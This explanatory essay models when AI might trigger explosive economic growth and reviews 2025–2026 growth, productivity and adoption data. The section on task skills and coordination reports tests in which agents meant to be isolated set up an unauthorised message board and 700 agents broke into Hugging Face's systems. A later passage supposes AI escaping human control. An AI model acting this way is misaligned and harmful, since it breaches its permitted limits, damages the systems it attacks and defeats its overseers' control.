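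### Task skills and coordination

Systems that each do a small part of the work must also work well together. Imas and colleagues distinguish competence (skill at tasks) from coordination (the ability to work with others). Greater competence raises output per worker by the same proportion in firms of every size. Better coordination lets a firm grow larger before meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting goals outweigh the benefits of dividing the work.

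In the paper's model, a team can be much more competent than any of its members. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has an overall competence of only 1.8, because the weaker skill limits the overall score. A writer with the opposite scores also has 1.8. As a team, they average 5 at each task, so their overall competence is 5. In the paper's main example, all 14 people therefore keep their jobs when AI reaches the average person's level, although the specialists' pay falls by 30%. Specialised AI systems could form strong teams in the same way if they coordinated well enough.

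The example uses this formula for a firm with *m* workers, human or AI:

output per worker = competence × exp(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*z* − 1)

Here *z* is the workers' average coordination. The exponential term is the gain from dividing work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term reduces output per worker in larger firms when *z* is below one. The best firm size is 1.75/(1 − *z*) − 1.

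| Coordination (*z*) | Best number of workers | Output per worker at that size, if competence is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (the specialists) | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | about 17 | 3.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 | 5.7 |
| above 1 | no limit | no limit |

Above a coordination level of one, a larger firm always produces more per worker, and in a large enough market a single AI firm eventually supplies almost everything. Market structure can change abruptly at this threshold, but the formula implies that productivity changes much more slowly. At a coordination level of 1.05, a firm with a million AI workers produces about 11.5 per worker, only twice the maximum for a firm just below the threshold.

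Today's AI appears to be well below it. Imas and colleagues cite estimates that doubling the number of agents on a task raises output by about 40–60%, though these leave out the value of finishing sooner. They also describe cybersecurity tests in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other set up an unauthorised message board, and a group of 700 agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper treats this as a breakdown, because the agents weren't carrying out their assigned tasks, but it also suggests that hundreds of agents can already pursue a common goal.

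According to EconoTimes's summary, better task skills may change the economy gradually, while crossing a coordination threshold could change it abruptly. Two of the paper's examples fit this. In one, a firm that employs both people and AI gradually replaces its specialists as AI's task skills rise from 3 to 3.4. In the other, coordination rises from 0.80 to 1.04, and specialist employment drops from twelve to zero at around 0.85, when AI-only firms become cheaper than human-only ones.

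That drop comes well before coordination reaches one, so it doesn't depend on unlimited returns to size. Better task skills can cause a sudden drop too. In the model, jobs disappear gradually if people and AI work in the same firms, but suddenly if they work in separate firms and the AI firms become cheaper.

Imas and colleagues model firms, jobs and wages rather than economic growth, and say that their scenarios aren't forecasts. A sudden loss of jobs doesn't necessarily cause a sudden rise in output. When AI-only firms first overtake human-only firms, the two have nearly the same costs, so prices and sales may barely change. Output rises as AI gets even cheaper and displaced workers start producing other things.

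### When the answer is yes

AI far below human level could double world output in four years if it took over roughly 25–44% of the world's work in that time at almost no cost. The share would have to be about half if people spent as much time checking its work as in the earlier example. Most large economies would also have to adopt it at about the same time, have enough chips and equipment, and find new work for displaced people.

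AI with very uneven abilities is the most likely to meet these conditions, because people can do the tasks it can't. AI that is poor at everything is the least likely to meet them, however cheap it is. AI skilled only at office work would have to do nearly all of it, unless other work could easily substitute for what people still had to do. Capable robots would therefore improve the chances considerably.

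A one-year doubling is much harder to reach this way. Machines would have to do almost all the work of making more machines, including the irregular repairs and construction that are hardest to automate. They could still be poor at law or literature, but they would no longer be far below human level at most of the work that produces physical goods.

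## Does automating AI research bring the two thresholds together or push them apart?

AI companies use their own models to help develop the next ones, so each improvement can speed up the research that leads to further improvements. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine able to surpass people at all intellectual work could also design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". This feedback could take AI past successive capability thresholds quickly. Economic output might rise soon afterwards or take years, because it depends on what AI can do outside AI companies and on how many firms use it.

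The feedback can also be too weak to sustain itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and chips stayed fixed. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, but this estimate is rough and the gain has been rising.

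### Why it can start inside a few firms

A developer can use a new model for AI research on the day it finishes training, while a hospital first has to connect it to patient records, satisfy regulators and retrain staff. AI research is also mostly computer work, and a simple test can often show whether a code change made training faster. In 2023 Davidson therefore expected AI to automate 20% of AI research before it could automate 20% of cognitive work across the economy.

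AI might also improve at research without improving much at other work. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. If each new model were twice as good at optimising training code but no better at selling insurance or running a building site, AI research would accelerate while output barely changed. Cunningham and colleagues call this division a strong simplification. Programming and much of mathematics would probably improve along with AI research, because their results are also easy to check, and some of the progress could spread to other work.

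Money can circulate inside one firm in a similar way. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for chips, which help produce better models. A company that accounts for 0.1% of world output could grow tenfold and still add less than 1% to the total.

Growth statistics would also miss much of the research itself. National accounts value research a company does for its own use mostly at cost, so if a laboratory's staff became ten times as productive on the same budget, GDP wouldn't change until somebody sold or used the results.

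### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson's 2023 report, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as an early formal model of AI takeoff, connects the two thresholds through the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do. That share determines both how much AI could add to output and how much it speeds up research on chips and algorithms.

In the model, AI trained with more effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) can do more tasks. Takeoff starts when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it can do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that training AI able to do all of them would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do 20%. During takeoff, investors spend more on AI because they see its value, and AI takes over more of the research that improves chips and algorithms.

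Davidson's median estimate was a takeoff of about three years. Effective compute would have to grow almost 22-fold a year to increase 10,000-fold in that time. Davidson expected it to grow more than fivefold a year, possibly as much as 100-fold. Takeoff would last 5.7 years at a steady fivefold rate and two years at a steady 100-fold rate.

AI speeds up AI research only modestly at first. At the 20% mark, Davidson expected AI to do between 20% and 40% of the cognitive work in AI research, which would make progress 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. AI's contribution then grows, and in the simulations it makes takeoff about 2.5 times shorter than it would be if AI did none of the research.

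The table gives Davidson's probabilities, assuming human-level AI arrives by 2100. The middle column covers the case where such AI takes about 100,000 times less computation to train than in the main estimate. The last column measures takeoff by the share of AI research tasks, so takeoff starts earlier.

| Takeoff lasts less than | Main estimate | If human-level AI is much easier to train | Measured by AI research tasks |
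|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% | 70% |

The 10,000-fold gap is the model's weakest number. Human brains have only about three times as many connections as chimpanzee brains, and tripling the size of an AI model and its training data takes about ten times as much computation. If a chimpanzee-sized model couldn't do 20% of tasks even after training for them, the gap might be as small as tenfold. But AI might reach 20% early through strengths such as memory and constant attention, and then need far more than 10,000 times as much effective compute to do the rest.

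The three-year figure also covers only what AI could do. Davidson guessed that if AI remained under human control, firms would take about ten years to go from using it for 20% of tasks to more than 95%.

Later work has changed some of the inputs. Davidson cited estimates that algorithms became about 1.7 to 2.3 times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues list newer estimates for language models that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because some cover only the first stage of training and others the whole process. Better algorithms alone would cross the 10,000-fold gap in 8.4 years at threefold a year, or in four years at tenfold. If training computation also grew 2.5-fold a year, these times would fall to 4.6 and 2.9 years, even without any further acceleration from AI researchers. Davidson's three-year figure therefore still looks plausible, but only if the estimated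 gap is about right.

### How research sectors reinforce each other

Newer models also describe the feedback more carefully. Most start from an equation for how research improves technology:

rate of improvement = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is the amount of research labour, and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is at most one because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. *β* is above zero because ideas get harder to find, so with a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth of technology slows as *A* rises.

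AI researchers can reverse this. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the step. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, and let AI do all the research on a fixed number of chips, *C*. Research labour is then *C* × *A*, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers. The equation becomes

rate of improvement = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

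Growth now speeds up if *λ* is larger than *β*. The ratio *λ*/*β* is the return to research, which is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of this ratio for AI and other software. The central values range from about 0.8 to 1.9, so some imply acceleration and others don't.

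*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this from one research sector to a network of them. In the technological feedback loop, better chips make AI researchers cheaper in every sector, and better AI software helps to design chips. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and people invest part of the extra output in more chips and research. Growth becomes super-exponential if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns. The paper calls any super-exponential growth "explosive", even if it is below 30% a year.

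A simplified version leaves out ordinary capital. Suppose AI does a share *f* of the tasks in every sector, and AI labour increases by 1%. Research effort then rises by *f*%, and better technology and higher output lead to more AI labour in the next round. The table shows how much each sector would contribute if *f* were 100%. The returns are illustrative, and the value for hardware is high because diminishing returns have been much weaker there.

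| Where AI works | Eventual increase in AI labour from each 1% |
|---|---|
| AI software research | 1.3% |
| Hardware research | 5% |
| Research in the rest of the economy | 0.32% |
| Production of goods and services | 0.6% |
| Total | 7.22% |

With partial automation, the total is 7.22 × *f*. Growth accelerates when this exceeds 1, so *f* must be above about 14%. The threshold is 13% in the full model from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*.

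Growth rises well before the threshold. If the human workforce keeps growing at its old rate, the simplified version multiplies long-run growth by (1 − *f*)/(1 − 7.22*f*), where *f* is the share of tasks AI does. This factor is 1.5 when AI does 5% of tasks, 2.2 at 8% and 6.6 at 12%. In the full model, growth also doubles at 8%. Hardware matters most in both versions. According to the column, automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on super-exponential growth as automating one in ordinary production.

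These thresholds are far below the 25–44% of work that AI had to take over to double output in four years, but crossing 13% means only that growth keeps speeding up, however slowly it starts. Davidson and colleagues note that output could still take many decades to run away if the feedback were only just strong enough.

The low threshold also depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks being one. At that value, a task keeps the same share of total spending however cheap it becomes, so a given percentage increase in AI labour always raises output by the same percentage. If the elasticity is lower, as Jones and Tonetti argue, the human tasks increasingly limit output and the feedback weakens. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but find that growth can still accelerate if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough, so a one-time move to 13% wouldn't be sufficient.

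### A singularity within six years

In a simple simulation in the paper, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years.

In the simplified version, if the return to software research is 0.83, the lowest estimate Tadepalli collected, fully automating software research alone isn't enough to make growth accelerate, because each 1% of extra AI labour leads to only 0.83% more. If AI also does 5% of the work elsewhere, that adds another 0.3%, which brings the total to 1.13% and makes growth accelerate.

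A singularity in such a model is a date at which some quantity becomes infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity, and compares it to singularities in physics, which show where a model must stop working. The equations could still describe a large part of the rise before that date. Super-exponential growth doesn't always lead to a singularity. If the rate of improvement is *A* × log *A*, growth keeps speeding up forever, but *A* is finite on every date.

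The six years start when AI does all software research, which is itself a high capability threshold. The simulation leaves out weak links, and in its equations any amount of extra research labour speeds up progress immediately. A real economy would also have to build the chip plants and power stations that the economic loop funds.

Rapid growth in AI labour wouldn't necessarily mean rapid growth in output. In the simplified version, if AI does only 5% of the work outside software, 1% more AI labour eventually raises output by 0.046%, so AI labour must multiply by about 3.5 million to double output. If AI did half the work outside software, a 4.5-fold increase would be enough.

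The strength of the link between AI and output also affects the four-year/one-year test. Suppose output is proportional to 1/(years until the singularity). Output then completes a four-year doubling four years before the singularity, and the first one-year doubling starts two years before it, so takeoff is slow. If output is instead proportional to the fourth root of 1/(years until the singularity), the first one-year doubling starts about 13 months before the singularity, when no four-year doubling has been completed, so takeoff is fast. A weaker link therefore delays growth and makes it more abrupt.

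If AI continued to do only 5% of the work outside AI research, and AI labour grew in inverse proportion to the time left before the singularity, output would complete its final one-year doubling only about nine seconds before the singularity. No economy could behave like this, because AI would either spread to more tasks long before then or run out of chips and energy.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

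In models like the one Ord describes, software gets more efficient, so the same chips run more AI researchers. Ord points out that this is an explosion in efficiency, or in the amount of labour, and that AI might also become more intelligent. The difference between more labour and more intelligence matters because, as Tadepalli shows, if only the number of researchers mattered, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than a leading expert.

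Tadepalli defines capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as how much research each unit of computing power produces on those tasks. If efficiency improves but capability doesn't, the tasks that still need people limit progress. At the paper's main elasticity of 0.61, AI that did half the tasks at no cost could raise research effort at most 5.9-fold. If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, the same chips are spread over more tasks. A company with 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000 can at most double its research effort, even if AI can do every task.

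AI progress on a fixed stock of chips accelerates indefinitely only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough. Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. Each doubling of that length lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that people still do. Tadepalli estimates efficiency mainly from how quickly the computation needed to reach a fixed score on science questions has fallen.

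| | Return, main estimate | 95% range | Simulations in which it exceeds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |

Both returns exceed one in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the ranges simply cover the published evidence, which is noisy and historical. A more informative result is that the return to efficiency is the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, more than learning everything else combined.

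Making AI much cheaper but no more capable would help the economy only to a limited extent, because the tasks it fails at would still limit output. More capable AI is more useful to the wider economy, provided that its new skills aren't confined to AI research.

### Work that takes time however many researchers do it

Research might not proceed at unlimited speed even with an unlimited number of excellent AI researchers. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that growth models have overlooked this possibility. A second identical factory doubles output, but a second team that makes the same discovery as the first adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if a project has enough separate useful tasks for them.

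Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test the results, usually several times. AI research also has steps that must happen in order. If a project needs ten experiments that each depend on the one before and take three weeks, it lasts at least 30 weeks. More chips allow more projects at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each one.

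The ability to divide and coordinate research can itself improve. AI copies can share code and results without years of training, so replacing human teams may bring a large one-time gain. Later progress depends on how fast this ability keeps growing:

- If it grows at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual models still hold.
- If it grows more slowly than that but faster than technology, an explosion still happens, only later.
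- If it grows more slowly still, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

Nobody has good measurements of this ability, so past returns to research can't settle the question, as Trammell acknowledges. AI could also speed up research without extra copies, such as by choosing better experiments. Trammell suggests giving differently sized groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and finding the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

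Ord reaches a similar conclusion by considering how long each turn of the loop takes, from one improvement in AI to the next. Suppose each turn doubles AI's ability. If the first turn takes a year and each later turn takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many turns fit within two years, and the model has a singularity. If every turn takes at least a month, ability can double at most 12 times in a year, a 4,096-fold increase, which would be extraordinary progress but not a singularity.

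The loop through factories is much slower. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a fully automated economy would take about one to two years to double, after several years of building up the machinery industry. Software could improve many times in that period. Long experiments slow capability gains and keep them closer to economic growth, but construction would probably still be slower than the experiments.

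### Chips for experiments

Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for running AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If automation multiplied the number of researchers by 100 and the stock of chips stayed the same, each would have a hundredth as much computing power for experiments, or less once the company set aside chips to run the automated researchers.

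Good researchers can partly make up for this by choosing their experiments carefully, and better algorithms reduce the computing power some experiments need. The important question is how far research labour can replace experiments. One study used changes in their relative prices to estimate this, but Cunningham and colleagues call its findings inconclusive. Tadepalli's model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, so it can't show whether too little computing power for experiments or training would stop an explosion.

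AI might also improve only some parts of the process. If two steps each use half the computing power and AI reduces one step's use to almost nothing, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. Progress would speed up and then slow down again unless AI also learned to improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new types of model.

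A shortage of chips ties capability more closely to the economy. A company that can't progress through software alone has to pay for chips and electricity, either by selling useful AI or by persuading investors that it soon will. Capability then can't get far ahead of revenue, although revenue can grow a great deal before it affects world output.

### How much would other research speed up?

Automated AI research could also raise output by producing AI that speeds up other sciences. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Ben Jones (not the Jones who works with Tonetti) identifies three things that determine how much a field would gain: the share of its research tasks that AI can do, how good AI is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress. Better AI speeds up research in proportion to the share of the research budget that goes to machines. If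 that share is 30%, machines that are 10% better speed up progress by about 3%. The share falls as machines improve, unless they also take over more tasks.

A discovery usually starts with an idea, which then needs a lot of testing. In a 2026 talk, *AI in Research & Development*, Ben Jones describes how the AI system GNoME proposed about ten times as many stable materials as people had known before. Someone still has to find out which of them are useful. In a survey for *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

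Ben Jones and co-authors' field-by-field estimates for AI that does all non-physical research come from Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which combines 207,000 research sessions with a survey of 528 researchers and an economic model. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), AI's present abilities could roughly double research output in computer science and statistics, while automating all the non-physical work could raise it 15- or 16-fold. The report presents these figures as scenarios based on assumptions rather than as forecasts.

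In the task model, a modest difference in the amount of physical work can explain the gap between this gain and the three- or fourfold gain in chemistry and biology. At an elasticity of 0.5, research output rises 16-fold if AI does 75% of the work at no cost, but only fourfold if it does 50%. AI research is among the fields with the most to gain, so AI could improve much faster than medicines or materials.

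Even a general fourfold speed-up wouldn't by itself push growth past the economic thresholds. Total factor productivity in US private business has grown 1.2% a year since 1950. Four times that is 4.8%, well short of the 19% annual growth that doubles output in four years, and growth would gradually slow again as ideas got harder to find. Faster research would have a much larger effect if it led to machines that could take over physical work.

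### When growth follows soon, and when it takes years

Automating AI research pushes the thresholds furthest apart when software can keep improving without new chips and the new abilities are narrow or slow to spread. AI could then reach or pass human level while economic growth was still close to 3%. Companies might delay growth further by keeping their best models for research instead of selling them. Davidson thought they might do this until research brought smaller gains, and then deploy far more capable AI all at once.

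Growth would follow sooner if AI's new abilities covered most kinds of work and firms adopted them as fast as they appeared. Suppose cognitive work earns half of all pay, and firms go from using AI for 20% of that work to 95%, at almost no cost. The table shows how much this adds to annual growth, leaving out other kinds of progress.

| Time firms take | Tasks needed in fixed proportions | Elasticity of substitution of 0.5 |
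|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 20% | 43% |
| 10 years | 6% | 11% |

If adoption takes three years, as long as Davidson's capability takeoff, growth is fast enough to double output in four years, though in the fixed-proportions case it must continue through the fourth year. If adoption takes ten years, as Davidson expected, the same automation makes growth fast by past standards but too slow to double output in four years.

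Highly capable AI could shorten that delay by redesigning offices around itself, helping firms meet regulations and developing better robots. AI that escaped human control wouldn't have to wait for firms to adopt it. Physical work would still take longer, because people or machines have to build the robots, chip plants and power stations. If growth depends on those, it could trail the automation of AI research by several years, even when the research itself speeds up sharply.

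## Why has GDP growth changed so little while AI capability has risen so far?

Since 2025, AI's abilities have risen much faster than economic output. In July 2025, the best AI system scored about 5% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems from Epoch AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. An OpenAI model helped derive a new result in theoretical physics in February 2026, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

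World output kept growing at a little over 3% a year. Three possible explanations are that firms are slow to adopt AI, that the problems AI has solved account for little of the economy, and that GDP does not measure some of the gain.

### Growth up to late 2026

In October, the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026).

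| Growth | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World output | 3.5% | 3.1% (forecast) |
| US output | 2.2% | 2.3% (forecast) |
| US output per hour worked | 2.3% | 2.1% (year to the third quarter) |

Factors other than AI also affect these figures. War in the Middle East has kept oil above $100 a barrel, and an IMF official said that world growth would have dropped to 2.5% in 2026 if countries and companies had not drawn on reserves and found other suppliers. Investment in AI partly offset the damage.

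US growth has varied a lot from quarter to quarter. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* (2026) gives annual rates of 0.5% for the last quarter of 2025, which included a government shutdown, then 2.5% and 2.2% for the first two quarters of 2026. The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%, and The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that it was raised to 4.3% in November. Growth over the four quarters was about 2.4%.

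Productivity figures are a better place to look for AI's effects, because they show whether each hour of work produces more. Productivity in US businesses outside farming has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, according to official figures in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But the timing of this pickup doesn't match AI's progress. Growth slowed from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, while AI was improving quickly, according to revised annual figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), concludes that the pickup probably has causes older than the spread of generative AI, whose own effect appears small so far.

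### Stanford's Takeoff Tracker

A change in the economy might show up in other measures before it shows up in total output. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 US indicators that should rise if AI were leading to explosive growth. Three of them come from a 2021 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, who concluded at the time that an "economic singularity" was not near.

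They compare each indicator with its own past. They fit a straight-line trend to its history, typically from 1997 to 2019, and model its usual ups and downs. They then simulate many versions of the years after 2019 in which the indicator keeps fluctuating as usual around its 2010 trend level. If the indicator's latest one-year average is at or above the 95th percentile of these simulations, they call it strong evidence of takeoff. They call it mild evidence from the 80th percentile up to the 95th, contradictory evidence at or below the 20th, and neutral between the 20th and 80th.

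| Rating, June 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business fixed assets |
| Mild | Information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; the 10-year real interest rate; capital's share of spending on electronics, counted through the whole supply chain; the highest such share in any industry |
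| Contradictory | None |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), last updated in August, gives the same totals for May 2026: two strong, three mild and seven neutral. It finds no decisive evidence of a transformation.

Both strong ratings are weaker evidence than they sound. Capital's share of income and the share of software and research were rising long before modern AI. The simulations hold each indicator at its 2010 level, so an old trend can eventually earn a strong rating just by continuing. The researchers chose this rule deliberately because they consider a lasting trend evidence in itself, but the rating can't show that AI sped the trend up. The same applies to labour's share of output, which fell to 53% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947.

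Some ratings will also be high by chance. If nothing had changed since 2010, each of the 12 indicators would still have a 20% chance of a mild or strong rating, so we would expect two or three such ratings, and there are five. That is suggestive, but several indicators measure related things, such as software and computing equipment, so they are likely to rise together.

The supply-chain indicators relate most closely to machines building more machines. They measure the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, including at suppliers and their suppliers. If machines made everything needed to make more machines, that share would reach 100%. In electronics, it is flat or falling slightly.

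### A building boom with little effect on GDP

AI investment affects output before anyone uses the finished data centres. *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates this effect with a model of the US economy that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. Spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment in them has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US GDP. The part of this spending above the 2015 to 2022 trend amounts to 1.3% of GDP, and Furman runs the model with and without that part.

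The AI investment boom had raised US GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, because around three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports. An imported chip counts as investment, but statisticians subtract it as an import, so it adds nothing to GDP. Rising share prices also made households richer and encouraged them to spend, and including this brings the effect to about 0.6%. Since the boom began in mid-2024, that is roughly a quarter of a percentage point of extra growth per year.

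Furman had earlier estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025, a figure The Economist quotes. That estimate and the new one can both be right because they measure different things. The earlier figure shows which kinds of spending grew. The simulation estimates how much smaller the economy would be without the boom, after allowing for imports and for the higher interest rates that hold back other investment.

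Imports do count towards world output, because another country produces them. According to Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* (2026), the IMF expects the economy of Taiwan, a major supplier of AI hardware, to grow 10.7% in 2026. At that rate, its output would double in less than seven years. The boost to world output is small, however, because extra spending worth 1.3% of US GDP is only about 0.3% of world output.

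The boom is also narrow. US spending on building factories fell 22% over the past year after adjusting for construction costs, and private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen as a share of GDP. An economy on its way to doubling its stock of machines every year or two would be building more factories.

None of these estimates includes what people produce by using AI. Furman thinks productivity gains from AI use are beginning to appear, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

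### Slow diffusion

Much of AI's recent progress is only months old, so firms have had little time to use it. According to surveys that The Economist cites, 41% of US workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. But only about 13% of working-age adults used it every day. The share of working hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025.

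These figures give a rough estimate of AI's effect on productivity. A review of studies in real workplaces found average gains of 15–30% when people used AI. If AI spread to another 1.6% of working hours and made each of them 15–30% more productive, total productivity would rise by

1.6% × 15% to 1.6% × 30%, or about 0.25% to 0.5%.

The Economist gives the same range but considers it too high, because workers may not spend the time they save on anything productive. Some also have to correct poor AI output.

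The calculation also shows that wider use alone wouldn't double output in four years. If AI assisted with every hour of work and made all of it 30% more productive, output would rise once by 30%, or about 7% a year if spread over four years. For faster growth, AI would have to do whole tasks without a person, or help people far more than it did in these studies.

Carollo and colleagues find that AI adoption is growing fast, but that most firms still use it lightly or not at all. Executives in a survey cited by The Economist used AI for about 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity. The August report from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that some recent surveys show workplace use falling, although the general trend is upward. Firms in four countries expect to use more of nearly every kind of AI over the next three years,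 with relatively large increases for robots and autonomous vehicles.

Adoption surveys can mislead because they count a firm that uses a chatbot for the occasional email the same as one that has automated its accounts department. Second Thoughts' *Anecdotes Everywhere, Evidence Almost Nowhere* (2026) cites a Census Bureau figure that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, and says it "tells us exactly nothing". The leading AI companies' revenue has more than quadrupled during 2026, which suggests that use has grown a great deal since these surveys.

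Earlier technologies also took a long time to raise productivity. Factories gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned factory floors to suit electric power. Personal computers were widespread for years before productivity growth picked up in the 1990s, and much of that improvement came from retailers that used computers to reorganise deliveries and stock.

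Measured productivity can even fall at first before it rises, a pattern the economist Erik Brynjolfsson calls the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm with 100 workers takes ten of them off customer orders for a year to redesign its work around AI. Sales fall by 10% while hours stay the same. National accounts don't count the redesign as output, so measured productivity also falls by 10%. If the ten then return and the new system makes everyone 20% more productive, measured productivity rises by a third in one year, but only 20% is a true gain and the rest is recovery from the dip.

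Brynjolfsson argued in early 2026 that the United States had passed the low point, citing an estimate that productivity had grown 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its ten-year average (The Decoder, *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*). The official figure for 2025 is now 2.3%, below the 2024 rate. The Decoder cautions that spending on AI infrastructure could have caused much of the growth in output, and that Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. Research at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, cited by The Economist, found underlying productivity gains close to zero once such investment is left out. Tighter immigration rules may also have raised average productivity by reducing the number of workers in farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low.

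The J-curve is difficult to test with national figures alone because it seems to fit both weak growth, which could mean that firms are still reorganising, and strong growth, which could mean that the reorganisation has begun to raise productivity. The recent data don't show an obvious dip. Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle, so if there is a dip, other sources of growth are offsetting it.

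Slow diffusion is a good explanation for why AI hasn't yet caused rapid growth, especially when it comes to abilities that AI gained only in 2026. But it doesn't guarantee that rapid growth will follow, because AI may still be able to do only a small part of firms' work.

### Hard problems are a small part of the economy

Mathematicians would value a proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly because so many people have failed to find one, but that difficulty is a poor guide to how much a proof would raise output. Suppose a country employs 10,000 research mathematicians among 160 million workers and pays each of them three times the average wage. They would earn about 0.02% of all pay. If AI did all their work for free and they found other jobs, output would rise by a few hundredths of a percent at most. The discoveries could be worth far more in the long run, but only after someone had turned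 them into useful products.

Researchers tend to test AI on difficult problems with answers they can check. Most paid work is different. Nurses, electricians and shop managers do many things that nearly any adult can learn, often in places that are not set up for machines. AI can therefore go from 5% to 97.6% on a mathematics test while making almost no progress on this work.

This explains the mathematics better than it explains AI's progress in office work. The Stanford researchers use payroll data from 25,000 US firms and sort occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with. The most exposed fifth of occupations accounted for 38% of the workers in the sample, and the least exposed fifth for 6%. The sample doesn't represent the whole US labour market, but it suggests that AI could affect much more than a few specialised jobs. However, AI can't necessarily do an exposed job alone.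 A large share of workers may have some tasks that AI can do, but those tasks may make up only a small part of their working day.

The employment data show AI's effects in a few places. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, employment has grown 1.1% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 2.0% in the least exposed. The difference is much larger for workers aged 22–25, whose employment fell 3.8% a year in exposed occupations and rose 2.0% in the least exposed. Employment fell sharply among young software developers and customer service workers, but rose among young home health aides. Declines were more common in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI than in those where they work with it.

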